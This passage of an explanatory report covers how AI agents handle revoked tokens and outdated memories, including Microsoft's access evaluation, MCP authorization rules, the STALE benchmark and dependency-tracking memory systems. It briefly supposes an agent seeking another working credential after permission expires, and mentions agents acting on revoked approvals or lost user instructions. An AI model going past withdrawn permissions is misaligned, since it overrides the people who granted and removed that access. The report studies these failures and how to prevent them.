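CAE is limited by how few services support it. ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft's own services and could inspect 740 of them. Only 33, or 4.5%, supported CAE. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, was among those that showed no sign of supporting it. Microsoft has been adding services, including Azure DevOps in 2025 and Power Platform in August 2026, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Other companies can't build CAE into their own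 services because Microsoft offers no public interface for it.

Even where a service supports CAE, it applies only if the program that requests the token opts in, and ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs request ordinary tokens. A thief with an unprotected refresh token can also request ordinary tokens. The administrator can then stop further renewals, but the thief's last ordinary token works until it expires.

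Some changes never produce a signal. For example, turning on multifactor authentication produces one only if the administrator uses an old setting for individual users, not the policies that Microsoft now recommends. Changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach a service. If someone removed the release manager from the group that let her approve deployments, an agent using her token might keep that right until the next day. When such a change must apply at once, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

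According to the section on leases, a revoked token stays usable for half its lifetime on average, which gives a rough idea of how reliable revocation signals have to be. The average is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 14 hours for a 28-hour token without a signal. If signals take five minutes to arrive, the 28-hour token has the shorter average window only if at least 97% of revocations produce a signal that reaches the service. Its worst case is also 28 hours, compared with one hour for the shorter token.

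CAE doesn't require the long token lifetime. Only 7 of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued tokens with the extended lifetime. An administrator can also bring the lifetime of CAE tokens back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting any rule on how often users must sign in. For an agent that handles anything important, this setting seems better because it combines notices with a short time limit, as the Andrew file system did.

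Agents that sign in under their own identity get less protection than those that sign in as a user. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE covers such programs only for requests to Microsoft Graph. It responds to three events: an administrator disables the identity, an administrator deletes it, or Microsoft's software judges it to be at high risk. Administrators can also trigger the third event themselves, using a command described in Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). The command marks an application as compromised. Entra ID then revokes the application's access, and a separate policy can stop it from signing in again. CAE doesn't cover managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud creates and looks after for programs running there.

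A mistaken revocation takes longer to reverse than to make. If an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account as enabled, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes. An automatic system that disabled accounts on weak evidence could therefore interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

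Many agents now obtain tokens under the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and the agent's software asks an authorization server for a token to use them. The revision of 28 July 2026 was still current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). That revision requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, a newer version of OAuth, the standard that Drift and Context.ai used.

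The Model Context Protocol requires the agent's software to name the server it wants a token for, and servers must refuse tokens issued for other servers. A server also may not pass the agent's token on to another service. These rules prevent a thief from using one server's token at another. They would not have stopped the Drift intruder, who used Salesforce's tokens at Salesforce.

The rules on token lifetime are less strict. Notes by spinchange on the November 2025 revision list short-lived access tokens as recommended, not required. A contributor to MCP's guidance on refresh tokens, writing for the software company Arcade, gives 15 minutes as a possible lifetime.

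For an agent that works for days, the refresh token matters more. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's software can ask for long-lived access with a scope called "offline_access", but it must not assume that it will get a refresh token, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one. MCP servers should not ask for this scope on the agent's behalf, because the tool does not need long-lived access, even if the agent wants it. The MCP guidance also warns that a malicious program could falsely register as one that supports refresh tokens, and it lets authorization servers apply further checks, such as a list of approved domains, before they issue one.

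An agent's designer therefore has to plan for jobs that outlast the agent's permission. If the authorization server refuses a refresh token, the agent will need its user to authorize it again when the access token expires, perhaps after 15 minutes. The agent should save its progress and ask the user, rather than look for another credential that still works.

The MCP specification doesn't cover the implementation details of the authorization server, so two tools that both follow MCP may differ greatly in how soon they react to a revocation. The agent's software can partly check this in advance, because an authorization server that supports revocation requests or introspection has to list their addresses in its public configuration file. If the file lists neither address, as with Entra ID, and the service doesn't receive pushed signals, the designer should assume that a revoked access token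 will work until it expires.

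## The STALE benchmark: whether agents notice that a memory is outdated

An authorization server can notify an agent that a token has been revoked, but no equivalent exists for most of what the agent remembers about its user. Often the only sign of a change is a remark about something else. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they enjoy cycling ten miles to work, then later complain that a doctor wants their leg in a cast for another six weeks. The assistant should stop planning around the bicycle, even if the user never mentions it again.

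STALE, a benchmark released in May 2026, tests whether language models and memory systems notice such changes. Its developers call them implicit conflicts, meaning that a later statement makes an earlier one untrue without explicitly contradicting it. In a same-attribute conflict, both statements concern the same thing, such as where the user lives. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing rules out another, as the broken leg rules out cycling.

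| Conflict | Earlier statement | Later remark |
|---|---|---|
| Same attribute | The user has lived in Seattle for some years | They are arranging utilities for a new place in Austin |
| Propagated | They insulate their windows against coastal damp and frost | They are sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering of their agaves |
| Propagated | They see friends twice a week and keep those nights free | They have started night shifts and usually have one free evening a week |

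Propagated conflicts are the conversational version of a failed premise, like the earlier example of a message that Dana had left the company.

### Three ways of asking

STALE includes three separate questions about each scenario. The table uses simpler names for them, with the developers' terms in brackets.

| Question | For the cyclist | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (state resolution) | Does the user still cycle to the office? | Recognising that this has probably changed |
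| Loaded (premise resistance) | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route could they take tomorrow? | Pointing out the problem with the assumption |
| Open (implicit policy adaptation) | How should I get to a meeting at the office tomorrow? | A plan that suits someone with a leg in a cast, such as a taxi |

The direct question gives the agent the most help, because asking whether something is "still" true suggests that it may not be. Requests in ordinary work lack this hint and are more likely to resemble the loaded question. For example, "Get Dana to sign this" assumes that Dana is authorized to sign, and the person asking may not know that she no longer is.

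### Making and grading the scenarios

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of each type, and therefore 1,200 questions. Language models wrote most of the material:

1. Qwen3.5-Plus received one of 104 personal attributes, such as bedtime or commuting, and wrote the earlier statement.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote the later remark, which could not negate the earlier statement or mention its subject matter.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions. The loaded question could not contain anything from the later remark, and the open one could not contain anything from either statement.
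4. At least one researcher reviewed each scenario and accepted, edited or rejected it.
5. Models turned the two statements into short chats, and the developers placed these among 48 unrelated ones.

The resulting histories average about 152,000 tokens. The new facts can also go out of date. For example, a cast comes off after six weeks. A model therefore estimated how long each new fact would last, and the developers used these estimates to set the date of the questions.

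Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded each answer as a pass or a fail, using both statements and an explanation of the conflict. To check its grading, the developers graded 240 answers by hand and agreed with it on 95.8% of them. The model passed only 2 of the 133 answers that the developers had failed, and failed 8 of the 107 that they had passed. Seven of those eight were answers to open questions, so the published scores on open questions are probably a little low.

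### Going along with an outdated assumption

The table shows selected results, in percent, from the developers' code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. Each score for a question type covers 200 scenarios.

| System | Overall | Direct: same attribute | Direct: propagated | Loaded: same attribute | Loaded: propagated | Open: same attribute | Open: propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
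| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o mini with Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |

Loaded questions, which take the outdated fact for granted, caused by far the most failures. On same-attribute conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but challenged the outdated assumption in a loaded question only 30% of the time. So in at least 62% of those scenarios, it could tell that the fact had changed but still went along with the loaded question.

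The developers also conclude that recognising a change doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Gemini and Qwen did worse on open questions than on direct ones, but on propagated conflicts GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the open ones. A model can sometimes pass an open question by luck, such as by suggesting a taxi to someone whose broken leg it has overlooked. The judge had instructions to fail generic answers, which should have made lucky passes less common but doesn't rule them out.

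Propagated conflicts were harder for almost every system. To resolve one, a model has to infer a consequence that nobody stated. For example, a person who has agaves outside probably no longer gets coastal frost.

### Finding the new fact is not enough

The developers tested whether these failures could happen because the system's search didn't find the new remark among the 152,000 tokens. They used LightMem, a memory system that stores facts from conversations and retrieves 20 of them for each question.

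| Question | New evidence among the 20 memories | Old evidence ranked first | Failed although the new evidence was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Loaded | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Open | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

Search explains some of the failures, but most of the time the model received the new evidence and answered from the old fact anyway. In the Seattle scenario, LightMem correctly answered a direct question, saying that the user had moved to Austin. When another question assumed that the user still lived in Seattle and asked for neighbourhood resources there, the old Seattle memory ranked first and the best Austin memory tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle. A question that repeats the old fact resembles the old memory, so the search tends to rank the outdated memory above the current one.

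LightMem could have resolved the conflict earlier, when the new remark arrived. In 60.5% of scenarios, the old memory was among the three that LightMem compared with the new one, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. Both versions therefore usually stayed in the store, with neither given priority, and the model had to choose between them each time.

Models that read the whole history don't seem to reconcile the two statements either. The developers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in two Qwen models. The models gave the earlier chat little weight while reading the later one. On open questions, they gave relatively more weight to the later chat when they answered correctly. With at most 20 scenarios in each group, this is weak evidence about the cause, but it is consistent with models choosing between the old and new statements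 only when asked a question.

### How far to trust the scores

Each scenario contains one change and one remark that reveals it. The developers removed any background chat that might add to this evidence. This makes STALE harder than real use, where a person with a broken leg would probably mention it several times. STALE is also easier in one way, because real users change jobs, homes and plans over the same months, and those changes interact.

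STALE also lacks scenarios in which the old fact still holds, so it measures only one of the two opposite errors described in the first section. A system that doubted every memory could pass many direct and loaded questions without being penalised for pestering users about things that hadn't changed.

Gemini models wrote the questions and graded the answers, and a Gemini model came first by a wide margin. The hand-graded sample included Gemini 3.1 Pro and shows little sign of lenient grading. It is harder to check whether a model has an advantage on questions it wrote. GPT-5.2 wrote the later remarks, which evidently didn't help GPT-5.4 much.

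All of the memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, so their scores should be compared with the 8.7% that GPT-4o mini scored when reading the history directly, not with the frontier models' scores. Among the existing systems, only LightMem beat 8.7%. Zep's 6.0% suggests that its timestamps help little if the software doesn't first notice that a fact has ended. The developers' own repair, CUPMem, scored 68.0% with the same model, so the weak model wasn't the only reason the other systems scored low.

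### Newer results on STALE

The models originally tested date from early 2026. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on all 400 scenarios. Instead of the full history, it received about 5,700 tokens of retrieved excerpts, which contained both the old and the new statement in 58% of scenarios. It scored 39.5% overall. On loaded questions, it scored 21.5% for same-attribute conflicts and 12.5% for propagated ones. It scored higher on open questions (63.5% and 49.0%) than on direct questions (61.5% and 29.0%). These results support the earlier finding that models do poorly on loaded questions more than they support the finding of a gap between recognising a change and acting on it.

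Sun and He then had other models check each draft answer before the user saw it. An obvious check is to list the facts the draft relies on and look for outdated ones. With GPT-5.5, this found 88% of the outdated assumptions in answers to direct questions and all of them in answers to loaded ones, but only 38% in answers to open ones. A draft that recommends a weekend hike may assume the user lives in Seattle without naming the city. Their method also lists what has changed about the user and tests the draft against each change.

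This raised the score to 73.6%, or 73.8% with a judge from a different model family. A further version reached 87.9%, but it received all three questions about a scenario together. The direct question reveals which fact to doubt, so 87.9% is an upper bound for a system without this help.

Sun and He also tested the method that scored 73.6% on STALE on 237 items where nothing relevant had changed. It wrongly declared a fact outdated at most 5% of the time for any kind of item. But it rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly by adding a question to the user, and model judges considered most of those questions unnecessary. A version that made only corrections rewrote 3% of the answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE, so it seems the better choice for most assistants.

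*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the propagated conflicts into a different task, in which an agent rejoins a team after others have changed the shared plans. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% with the best of the simpler methods and 88.8% when software first checked which memories the agent could still act on. The same check raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 28.3% with the basic method to 52.3%. These scores can't be compared with the original ones. The new task is probably easier, since Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 46% on propagated conflicts in the original format.

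As of December 2026, 73.6% is the best of these results in which a recent model handled each question separately across all 400 scenarios. It required several extra model calls per question. How well the strongest current models would do unaided is unknown.

Two other tests found related weaknesses. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were better at spotting a conflict between memories than at expressing appropriate doubt or asking the user to settle it. *MemTrace* (2026) tested three memory systems on questions with false premises. The systems corrected the premise only 14.6% to 35.1% of the time. Most of the failures were refusals to answer, and the systems invented answers in under 5% of cases. Stopping when unsure does less harm than acting on an outdated memory, as an agent does when it plans the bicycle route.

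### An old fact beside its replacement

STALE's long histories make it hard to isolate the effect of an outdated memory. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave a model just four numbered statements and told it that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. In one condition, the model saw the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated version of that fact took the place of one unrelated statement.

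| Model | Current fact and three unrelated ones | Current fact, outdated version and two unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 new errors were the outdated value. Retrieving more text didn't help either. When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the current fact.

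The test used invented facts, which complicates the result. In one example, the memory first lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and later replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training rather than the older memory. The test also covered only 74 questions and two fairly small models from one family.

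*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Plain similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time, because a question that names the cyclist matches both versions about equally well. Sorting the best matches by date raised the share of current facts in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%. But the old version was usually still in the retrieved text, and one of the two models tested answered less accurately with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones.

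A memory system can therefore score well on search and still lead a model to wrong answers. Murshed compared two storage methods that ranked the same statement first for all 468 test questions and differed only in what came after it. When the statements showed no dates, one model's accuracy differed by 29.5 points between the methods and the other's by 65.6. Removing the outdated version avoids the problem, but the software must first recognise that two statements describe the same fact. A method that matched full names ranked the current fact first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% of the time once later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

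Dates help only if they are right. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a current value from a trusted tool and an outdated note. The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note. When the note looked newer than the tool's value, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed it in up to 100% of cases. A date just one day later than the tool's caused most of the effect. Hu and Ramachandran scored the chosen actions against fixed answers, without a model judge.

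An agent's own software could produce such a misleading date by accident. If it rewrites an old memory during routine cleanup and stamps it with the current date, the fact looks new. The separate date fields described in the section on temporal databases would prevent this, provided the model is given the right one.

Some later benchmarks test more than a single change. Memora, described in Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, spreads revisions and contradictions over weeks and months of conversations. Xiong and colleagues found that their check gave no consistent benefit there, because Memora supplies explicit replacements that ordinary memory systems can already use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, include questions about the past, which a system fails if it deleted an outdated fact instead of keeping it as history.

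### When nobody mentions the change

Every STALE scenario contains a remark from which a careful reader could infer the change, but often changes come with no such remark. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) introduces StaleWorld, a set of 787 tasks in simulated apps, to test that case. In one example, an agent looks up a friend's payment account from a phone number, sends money and remembers the account. The number then passes to someone else. No message reports this, so an agent that reuses its memory pays the wrong person.

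Each main test ran six times in a row, and the data changed after the third run. A parallel series without the change served as a control. Agents that retrieved and reused their memories succeeded 83.4% of the time before the change and 18.4% after it. They acted on the wrong target 143 times, in 16.8% of the relevant runs. Agents without memory, which had to look everything up again, acted on the wrong target once and succeeded 68.9% of the time.

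The conversation contained no evidence of the change, so the agent could find out only by checking the live data before it acted. Ren and Zhang's main alternative stores the few facts behind each remembered answer and checks them against the apps before reusing the answer. It succeeded 70.6% of the time after the change, acted on the wrong target once, and cost about a quarter less per success than working without memory.

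## Dependency records: withdrawing conclusions that rested on an outdated fact

Ren and Zhang's method works because the software stores the facts behind each remembered answer. Once an agent learns that a fact has changed, it can also use such a record to find which other conclusions it has to reconsider. Long before language models, in 1978, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a separate module that records a program's beliefs and the reasons for them. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) surveyed the work that followed and judged that Doyle's main contribution was the idea of a separate module rather than any particular algorithm.

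### Withdrawing one of five beliefs

In a truth maintenance system, some beliefs come from outside, such as a user's statement. Every other belief has one or more justifications, each of which lists the beliefs it relies on. The system keeps such a belief as long as at least one of its justifications holds.

Suppose an agent that arranges travel and meetings holds five beliefs about a user called Maya:

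| | Belief | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A | Maya lives in Seattle | She said so |
| B | Maya's team works Pacific hours | The team handbook |
| C | Maya's nearest large airport is Seattle–Tacoma | A |
| D | Maya's trip to Denver should start at Seattle–Tacoma | C |
| E | Meetings with Maya should fall between nine and five Pacific time | A alone, or B alone |

Maya then tells the agent that she has moved to Austin:

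1. The system withdraws A.
2. It follows the links from A and suspends C and E, then D, which relies on C.
3. It looks for other justifications. E still has B, so the system restores it.
4. C and D have no other justification, so the system withdraws them.

If an agent only replaced "Seattle" with "Austin", it would still start the Denver trip from the wrong airport, but if it discarded everything it had concluded from the old address, it would forget Maya's working hours.

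Withdrawing a belief is different from believing the opposite, a distinction that *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) takes from the classical theory of belief revision. Once D is gone, the agent has no reason to start the trip in Seattle, but it hasn't learned that the trip should start somewhere else. Seattle could still be the right starting point, for example if Maya is visiting that week.

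Step 3 must ignore circular support. Suppose the agent had also recorded D as a reason for C, because Maya's trips seemed to start at that airport. After the move, C and D would each justify the other, and neither would be withdrawn. McAllester therefore requires justifications to be non-circular. A language model could easily create such a loop by reading its own earlier conclusion and saving it as new evidence.

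Following the links takes time at most proportional to the size of the record. A variant that Johan de Kleer published in 1986 instead works out in advance every minimal set of starting beliefs that would support each conclusion. For E, the sets are A alone and B alone. Checking a conclusion is then a quick lookup, but the number of sets can grow exponentially. A conclusion that needs 20 facts, each with two independent sources, has over a million sets.

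In the systems McAllester describes, a program can withdraw beliefs but not the rules that connect them. A rule that might change, such as which airport serves a city, therefore has to be stored as a belief too.

### Finding the links when news arrives

The older programs drew conclusions by applying explicit rules, so they could record a justification for each one. A language model just writes its conclusion. Software can log what the model read beforehand, but *MemShift* (2026) points out that such a log only approximates what the conclusion depends on. If the model read twenty memories before choosing an airport, the log lists all twenty, even if only one mattered.

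CUPMem, the memory system that Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, presented along with their benchmark, doesn't store links at all. It sorts memories into areas of the user's life, with narrower slots inside each area, and looks for consequences whenever a new conversation arrives:

1. A language model extracts possible changes from the conversation.
2. The software collects old memories that the changes might affect. It looks in the same slots and in related areas, and adds the best matches from a search of the whole store.
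3. A model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When the user asks something, the model that answers may rely only on active memories. It can use stale ones as history, and an "unknown" mark stops it from falling back on the old value.

For example, when a user breaks a leg, the search extends from health to commuting and finds the memory about cycling. Nobody would have thought to record that this memory depended on the user's legs being uninjured.

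CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. The biggest gain was on loaded questions. GPT-4o mini alone failed all of them, but with CUPMem it passed 78% of those about same-attribute conflicts and 75% of those about propagated ones.

CUPMem did much worse on open questions, passing 32% and 43%, below what Gemini 3.1 Pro scored by reading the whole history. One likely reason is that a loaded question contains an assumption that the software can match to a retired memory and block. "How should I get to the office tomorrow?" has no such assumption, so the model has to infer without the software's help that the broken leg matters. A stronger model might do better with the same records.

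CUPMem also doesn't record second justifications. After Maya's move, a model would have to work out from scratch that her team still works Pacific hours. STALE can't show how often CUPMem wrongly retires a memory, because none of STALE's questions is about a fact that is still true.

TRACE, by Xiong and colleagues, uses two steps to avoid retiring memories that still hold. One model proposes many memories that new information might have undermined, and a second step checks each of them against the original messages. A memory isn't retired just because it shares a topic with the new information. If a user talks about trains, their itinerary still stands, but if they change their destination, a recommendation for the old one may not. Both steps rely on a model's judgment, so TRACE can still miss a dependency.

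### Following recorded links

PACMI, the memory system by Wang and colleagues, is closer to Doyle's original. It stores the links between memories and passes doubt along them. In an example based on theirs, an agent planning a trip learns that Hotel X is sold out on 10 January:

| Record | Link | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel X has rooms on 10 January | The news replaces it directly | Superseded |
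| Hotel X suits the trip | The first record supports it | Needs verification |
| Decision: stay at Hotel X | It uses the second record | Historical only |
| Hotel X has a pool | None | Active |

A record's state changes how high it ranks in a search but not its text. Active records rank higher for questions about the present, and superseded and historical records rank higher for questions about the past. The last record shows the advantage of links over similarity, because it resembles the first one and a system that retired similar memories might wrongly retire it too.

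But PACMI doesn't look for a second justification, so it would mark Maya's meeting hours as needing verification even though the team handbook still supports them. StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), checks for alternative support before it revises a memory. Its developers warn that it can still miss revisions or make unnecessary ones if it gets the dependencies wrong.

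Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases. Each had six old memories, one piece of news and three questions: one about the present, one that assumed the outdated fact, and one about the past. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for PACMI and some of the alternatives they tried.

| Method | Present | Outdated assumption | Past | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
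| A model rewrites old memories | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
| Imitation of CUPMem, without the search of related areas | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80 |
| Imitation of A-MEM, which links related notes | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

PACMI made 3 errors and the next best method made 29, a statistically significant difference. Following the links contributed little to this advantage. With link-following switched off, PACMI made 11 errors, which was not a statistically significant increase (p = 0.057). Most of the advantage came from a separate check for outdated assumptions in each question, which requires one more model call. Without this check, accuracy fell to 83%.

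The links may have mattered so little because the cases were small. The software could retrieve five records for each question and nearly always retrieved the news, so the model could usually work out the consequences without the links. Links might matter more to an agent with thousands of memories.

The benchmark also supplied the links, so the fact that PACMI found every affected memory shows only that its code follows links correctly when given them. Every case had the same chain of three memories, and none included a conclusion that should have survived because it had other support. The same model wrote and graded the answers. Wang and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is to compare supplied links with model-inferred links and deliberately damaged ones.

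Tether, the system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), infers justifications by having a model extract them from the conversation. The model receives only a limited part of the store, so it could miss a link to a memory outside that part.

Even perfect links only identify which conclusions an agent should reconsider. MemShift compares this with build systems, which recompile the parts of a program that depend on a changed file. Recompiling is deterministic, so a build system can safely discard an outdated part. When an agent withdraws a recommendation, the model has to generate a new one, which may be wrong.

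### A language model or a fixed rule

CUPMem and PACMI both use a language model to judge whether new evidence replaces an old memory. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) argues that ordinary code should pick the current value. The paper uses FactConsolidation, a test introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025). FactConsolidation gives a system a long list of numbered facts, some of which conflict, and tells it that facts with higher numbers are newer.

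In one method, GPT-4o mini read ten retrieved facts and answered directly. In the other, it only listed the facts that matched the question, and a line of code picked the one with the highest number. The second method got 78.0% of questions right, and the first got 67.2%. With the longest lists, of about 262,000 tokens, the gap widened, with scores of 82% and 61%.

That comparison also changed the prompt, the output format and the randomness of the model's answers. In a revised paper, Reddy and Challaram isolated the last step by letting the model pick from an extracted list too. Code was then only 2.0 percentage points better on average, and no better with the longest lists. They now conclude that models can track freshness, and that most of the gain came from finding the relevant facts before choosing among them. The paper's original title therefore claims too much. Code still has practical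 advantages, since it always gives the same result for the same candidates and an auditor can test it separately.

The newest value is not always the right answer, though. On 45 questions about updated facts from the LongMemEval benchmark, the method with code answered 26 correctly and the model alone answered 29. One question that the method with code got wrong was about a previous value, which a rule that picks the latest date can't return.

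*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a rule that scores conflicting claims by their age, the evidence that the software could verify, and how reliable the source has been on that subject. The rule ignores agents' stated confidence. Compared with always accepting the latest claim, it reduced wrongful overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another. Some of that reduction came from leaving more conflicts undecided, and this comparison did not test the rule against a language model.

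Like Zep's timestamps, a fixed rule helps only after something has detected a conflict. A rule about dates can't be used to infer that someone with a leg in a cast is probably no longer cycling to work.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) compared two methods of labelling memories as current or outdated. One used rules alone, and the other used rules but passed ambiguous cases to a language model. The software then withheld the memories labelled outdated from the model that answered. "Gain" is the percentage-point change in correct answers compared with showing that model every memory without labels.

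| Model | Labels correct: rules | Labels correct: rules and model | Gain: rules | Gain: rules and model | Gain: perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.2% | 79.9% | 0.0 | 0.9 | 17.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.2% | 85.7% | 1.3 | 9.6 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.2% | 89.7% | 2.6 | 14.2 | 23.6 |

The rules mostly failed when a fact changed and then changed back. If Maya moved from Seattle to Austin and back, the rules treated the last statement as a repetition of the first and gave Austin as her home. The two Claude models handled such cases well enough to be worth consulting, but GPT-4o mini made the labels slightly worse.

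A correct rule for discarding old facts can also reduce accuracy if a model groups the facts wrongly. On FactConsolidation questions that required two facts, GPT-4o mini often grouped facts about different things. The rule then kept only the highest-numbered fact in each group and discarded others that were still current, which reduced accuracy from 9% to 4%. When Vinayaka had the model split each question into steps first, discarding old facts raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. He had adjusted the prompt on the same questions, so these figures are more useful for explaining the failure than for predicting performance elsewhere.

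The evidence favours having a model judge whether two statements concern the same thing and whether one undermines the other, then having code compare dates, follow links and keep retired facts out of the answer. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) gives another reason to leave enforcement to code. It found that smaller models rarely detect a conflict between facts, while larger ones detect it but don't act on their own judgment of which facts can change.

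### What wrong deletion costs

Vinayaka also measured the effect of wrong labels. Starting from perfect labels, he replaced a growing share of them at random and asked GPT-4o mini 204 questions each time. Given every memory and no labels, the model answered 62.3% correctly. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Labels correct | Withhold "outdated" memories | Keep all memories, with labels | Questions for which the software withheld the current fact |
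|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 | +15.7 | 0% |
| 89.4% | +10.8 | +9.3 | 5.4% |
| 83.2% | +7.4 | +5.4 | 9.3% |
| 73.7% | +1.5 | −2.0 | 16.7% |
| 61.2% | −9.8 | −11.8 | 25.5% |
| 54.7% | −12.3 | −11.8 | 27.9% |

Withholding memories labeled as outdated helps a lot if the labels are accurate but does harm if they are wrong. Keeping every memory with its label attached is no safer, because a wrong label can cause the model to disregard a fact that is in its context.

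Removing a current fact by mistake hurts accuracy more than leaving in an outdated one. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka introduced only one kind of error at a time. At an error rate of 20%, withholding still improved accuracy by 18.0 points if the errors left outdated facts in, but by only 4.7 points if they removed current ones. At 40%, it improved accuracy by 10.7 points in the first case and reduced it by 3.3 in the second. A model that sees an old and a new address can still choose the new one, but it can't choose an address that the software has removed.

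These were random errors in an artificial benchmark, and real errors probably cluster in the difficult cases. An attempt to repeat the benefit on 100 new FactConsolidation questions was inconclusive. Vinayaka advises developers to test deletion on a labelled sample from their own system, and to keep all memories if they can't. He tried this by choosing a policy at each error level on half of the 204 questions and testing it on the other half. The chosen policies scored 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always withholding and 56.9% for never withholding.

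His results concern facts. The balance can be different for permissions, since an agent that keeps a revoked approval can release the wrong program to customers. Restrictions are more like the facts in his test, because once the OpenClaw agent had lost Summer Yue's instruction, nothing else in its context could replace it.

### Keeping an ended fact as history

In Vinayaka's experiments, "deletion" meant leaving a memory out of the text for one question. The memory stayed in the store, so the software could have included it the next time. If an agent instead erases or overwrites the stored memory, a wrong label becomes permanent. *MoM* (2026) makes this criticism of memory systems that overwrite facts as new ones arrive.

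Rewriting also erases facts that were correctly retired. In the PACMI test, the method in which a model rewrote old memories answered 42% of questions about the past, while a plain similarity search answered all of them. Someone who asks where Maya lived when she signed a lease needs the answer "Seattle", even though she now lives elsewhere.

An ended fact with its links intact is also easy to restore. If Maya's move falls through, a truth maintenance system can reinstate A, and C and D regain their justification at once. An agent that had erased C and D would have to work them out again, and it might not remember that it needed to.

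Poikarayil and colleagues found that an outdated fact next to its replacement can mislead a model even when the model can identify which is newer. The software should therefore keep the outdated fact in the store with its dates, but retrieve it only for questions about the past. MoM explains why this is harder for an agent than for an ordinary database. The software has to work out from free text which records describe the same fact, the model that writes the records makes mistakes, and the model that reads them receives only a few at a time.

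Sometimes a user wants a fact erased rather than archived. If Maya withdraws her consent for the agent to store her address, the agent must delete the address instead of keeping it as history. It must also delete "nearest airport: Seattle–Tacoma", which reveals roughly where she lived. MemShift's tests showed that the agent needs the dependency links to find everything it derived from the address. The links can also reveal personal information, so StateGraph recommends letting users correct and delete them along with the memories.

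## Withdrawn approvals: what agents do when permission ends during a task

Dependency records help an agent only after it learns of a change. If a manager withdraws an approval while the agent is halfway through a job, the agent may never find out. Santos-Grueiro ran the most direct test of what agents do in that situation, using five language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and the much smaller and older Qwen2.5-7B.

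### Approvals in released products

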